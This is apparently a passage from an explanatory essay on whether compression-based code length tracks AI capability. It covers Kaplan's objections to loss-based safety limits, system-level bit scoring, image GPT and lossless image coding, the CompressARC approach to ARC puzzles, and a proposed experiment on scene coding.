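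Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, centred his reply to Pachocki on this. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published on 4 December, gives Anthropic's own loss curve and compares loss with an index that combines many benchmarks. The numbers in this table come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post.

| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Capability index |
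|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in log-perplexity, or about 0.2% of the code length, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. For comparison, a similar index from the research group Epoch AI rates GPT-4 at 126 and GPT-5.3 Codex, released almost three years later, at 156. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 even though its code was about 3% shorter. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

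Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 is more favourable to Pachocki. Neither was a reasoning model, and the one with the lower log-perplexity scored 10 points higher. So the base model's code length may predict capability fairly well among systems that receive similar training afterwards, but it fails as a way to rank finished systems.

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve capability without affecting loss because the improvement involves few bits. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a hard problem a probability of 1/1,024, and further training raises this to 1/2. Encoding that answer then takes 1 bit instead of 10. A million tokens of ordinary code at 1.3 bits each take 1.3 million bits, so saving 9 bits on each of a few answers would not be visible in the total. Reasoning in words does not lower the model's perplexity either, as Pachocki notes.

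Pachocki proposed common limits based on loss and other measurements, which developers would agree not to cross until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in basing a safety limit on it. According to oaoage, he objects that loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous, and that a developer can change the loss by altering the training mix or the test format. For example, a company could put more code in the training mix and get a lower loss on its code without a matching gain elsewhere. By Lorica's account, Anthropic also warns that companies waiting at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

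Anthropic plans to track several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It also intends to share data with OpenAI. Each company tests its models on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights.

Capability and loss also began improving faster at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration in capability to roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning, during OpenAI's flat period. In 2026, loss dropped suddenly, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's shows a matching change of pace.

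Three METR researchers suggested a reason in a note on 5 December, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. They think models differ both in how well they predict one token and in how much they gain from producing many. Both indices let models use as many tokens as help them, so scores depend on both abilities, whereas log-perplexity measures only the first. The balance between the two has varied over time among OpenAI's models. Alternatively, the indices may miss progress among the most capable models. METR had warned in November that capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

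### Scoring a whole system in bits

Code length can be measured for the finished system instead of the base model. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, June 2026) treats a model, its tools and its sources of information as one decoder. The encoder and decoder share a problem statement, and the encoder sends only the extra bits the decoder needs to produce the target. A stronger system should need fewer extra bits.

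Code length can distinguish between systems that score equally badly on ordinary tests. If one system gives the right answer a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a trillion, both will almost always fail, but their code lengths for that answer are about 20 and 40 bits.

Qin and Zhang also allow the decoder to produce an output that differs from the target, as long as it matches the target on chosen properties. In one of their protein tasks, any sequence that passes the same functional checks as the original is acceptable. The encoder runs the system with up to N random seeds until one produces an acceptable output, then sends that seed's index, which takes ⌈log₂ N⌉ bits. If no seed works, the encoder uses arithmetic coding to send the original exactly. One more bit indicates which of the two methods was used.

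Suppose the task is to write a correct proof. Sending one particular 500-token proof at 1.3 bits per token takes 650 bits. If any correct proof is acceptable and one of 1,024 seeds produces such a proof, the total is 10 + 1 = 11 bits. The second measure would therefore capture proof-finding ability that a model gained through reinforcement learning and that its log-perplexity on ordinary code does not show.

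To value a component g, such as a search tool, they take the average code length L̄ without it and subtract the average with it:

$$\Delta_g=\bar L_{\text{without } g}-\bar L_{\text{with } g}$$

Qin and Zhang tested the method on reversed text, chess moves, proteins, questions answered with retrieved documents, and compressed stories. Adding components shortened the code in all five settings. In chess, for example, a program that encodes the rules can exclude illegal moves, so the model no longer assigns them probability. They describe the experiments as small and exploratory, and note that a component's value can depend on the order in which components are added. If a search tool and a database both supply the same 10-bit fact, the one added first is credited with all 10 bits.

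Their method makes code length relevant to systems like o3, but it loses some of the objectivity that attracted Burfoot to lossless compression. Somebody has to choose the tasks and decide which outputs count as equivalent, as in the information bottleneck. The method also doesn't count the decoder's size, so a system with a database of all the answers would need almost no bits. The Hutter Prize prevents this by including the decompressor in the total size. Their scores are therefore best for comparing versions of one system under fixed conditions.

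### Next-pixel prediction and lossless image codes

The evidence on images starts with image GPT, a transformer of the kind used for language, which Mark Chen, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (2020). They trained it to predict photographs one pixel at a time. To keep the sequences short, they shrank the pictures to between 32 and 64 pixels across and reduced their colours to a palette of 512, so each pixel took 9 bits instead of 24. The network's predictions gave a lossless code for these reduced pictures, but not for the original photographs.

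They froze the network and trained a probe to identify the main object in an image from the network's internal activity. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the probe was right 96.3% of the time, better than a standard network trained on labels. The probe worked best on the middle layers, probably because the last layers are specialized for predicting the next pixel.

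Networks with lower pixel loss generally had better features for the probe, which supports a link between code length and recognition. But when two networks had the same loss, the larger one usually had better features, so code length did not determine feature quality even when architecture and data were the same. The method also required far more computing than one that reached similar accuracy by comparing pictures instead of predicting pixels. OpenAI estimated that one of its larger networks took 2,500 days on a single graphics processor, compared with about 70 for the other method.

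Henighan and colleagues found in the same year that recognition kept improving as pixel loss approached its minimum. Researchers then focused more on other methods until *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025), a Google DeepMind study, examined scale again. The study trained a family of transformers on 32-by-32-pixel images and compared their pixel loss, their accuracy at naming objects and the quality of the images they generated.

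The best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and training data depended on the goal. Training data had to grow three to five times as fast for drawing as for recognition, so a network chosen for one would be a poor choice for the other. At higher resolutions, network size had to grow much faster than training data. The study concludes that computation is the main obstacle and forecasts that pixel-by-pixel modelling of images will become feasible within five years.

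The obstacle is the length of the sequences. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, while the photographed room, at 256 by 256, has 196,608, or 64 times as many. A standard transformer compares every position with every other, so the number of comparisons grows by a factor of 64², or 4,096.

Engineers have improved on Delétang and colleagues' results with full lossless codes for photographs. In *Large Language Models for Lossless Image Compression*, Kecheng Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a language model given pixels without adaptation performed well below the best existing image codecs. PNG, used in the earlier comparison, had been a weak baseline. They then adapted a language model to pixels by keeping track of the colour channels and training it further on images. The adapted model compressed standard image collections better than both conventional and learned codecs.

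In *Lossless data compression by large models*, Ziguang Li and colleagues (2025) present LMCompress, which uses a different large model for each kind of data and builds on image GPT for images. It compressed images to about half the size that JPEG XL, a modern image format, achieved. Like the headline results for Chinchilla, these sizes do not include the model. Li and colleagues concluded that the better a model understands data, the better it compresses them. They measured compression but assumed understanding, so the experiment supports only part of that conclusion.

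### CompressARC and puzzles without pretraining

Isaac Liao and Albert Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, tested a closer connection between compression and reasoning. Their program, CompressARC, solves Chollet's ARC puzzles by looking for a short code for each puzzle. It has never seen another puzzle, a photograph or a word of text. It works as follows:

1. CompressARC creates a new network of about 76,000 random weights for the puzzle.
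2. The network turns a set of latent numbers, z, into colour probabilities for every cell in every grid. This includes the answer grid, which is missing.
3. The program estimates how many bits it would take to send z and then correct the network's predictions for the known grids.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights and the distribution of z to reduce this total. It repeats this for about 2,000 steps, which takes around 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card.
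5. The program reads its answer from the network's predictions for the missing grid. As in the official test, it may give two answers.

The quantity it reduces is a two-part code:

$$L = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)+\sum_{i}-\log_2 P(x_i\mid z)$$

Here p is a standard bell curve, q is the distribution CompressARC has learned for z, and xᵢ are the cells of the known grids. The first term measures how many bits z carries. If q equals p, z is pure noise and adds no bits. The second term is the residual. In practice, Liao and Gu give it ten times as much weight, so the program minimises a modified code length.

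Suppose the puzzle's rule is to fill every closed outline with yellow. The puzzle has three example pairs and one test input, or seven known grids in total. If each grid has 100 cells, each in one of ten colours, encoding every cell separately takes 700 × 3.32, or about 2,325 bits. A network that draws the input and output grids separately has to store information for both, but one that has learned the rule can produce the three outputs from the information stored for their inputs, which saves nearly 1,000 bits. If it applies the same rule to the test input, it produces the correct missing grid.

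The missing grid contributes no bits, so the formula doesn't require that last step, but the network's structure makes it likely. Liao and Gu built the network so that reordering the examples, exchanging colours, or rotating and flipping the grids changes its output in the corresponding way. This makes it hard for the network to treat the test pair differently from the others. These symmetries are human knowledge about the puzzles, although they're much less specific than a list of possible rules.

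The program also doesn't count the bits needed to store its weights. At 32 bits each, they would take 2.4 million bits, about a thousand times the size of the example puzzle. CompressARC therefore doesn't produce a short self-contained program for the puzzle in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity. It succeeds because a short z and a suitably restricted network together favour simple rules.

It solved 34.75% of the public training puzzles and 20% of the harder evaluation puzzles. It could fill in regions, crop a picture or join dots with a line, but it had trouble counting, rotating or copying shapes, and applying rules that repeat an operation many times. It solved about 4% of ARC-AGI-2, a more difficult successor.

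CompressARC's score of 20% is far below those of current systems, which have largely solved the first version of the ARC test. A preview of o3 reached 87.5% on it in December 2024, using an enormous amount of computation, and GPT-5.2 Pro passed 90% a year later. Those two results come from a different, partly secret set of puzzles, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

Its score still shows that about a fifth of the evaluation puzzles can be solved without pretraining. This result counts for more under Chollet's definition, which values skill relative to prior knowledge and experience, than it does as a raw percentage. It is also one of the few demonstrations that searching for a shorter code can solve a new problem. But it does not rank systems by code length, and models with vast pretraining and reinforcement learning scored much higher.

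### The missing comparison for scenes

No published study appears to compare lossless scene coding with scene understanding across a range of systems. Image GPT comes closest, but its test was naming the main object in a small picture, which does not require locating anything. SceneRig and its competitors have scores for object count and position, but no measurement of the bits needed to restore each photograph exactly. LMCompress compresses photographs losslessly but does not test the model's understanding of their contents.

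A suitable experiment would have each system losslessly compress the same unseen videos of rooms, then answer questions about objects, distances and what lies out of view. It would have to count model size and computation the same way for every system and keep the training data similar. It would also need precise measurements, because knowing what is in a room may save only a small share of the bits. The BVB benchmark already has suitable questions about real indoor scenes, but it does not measure code lengths.
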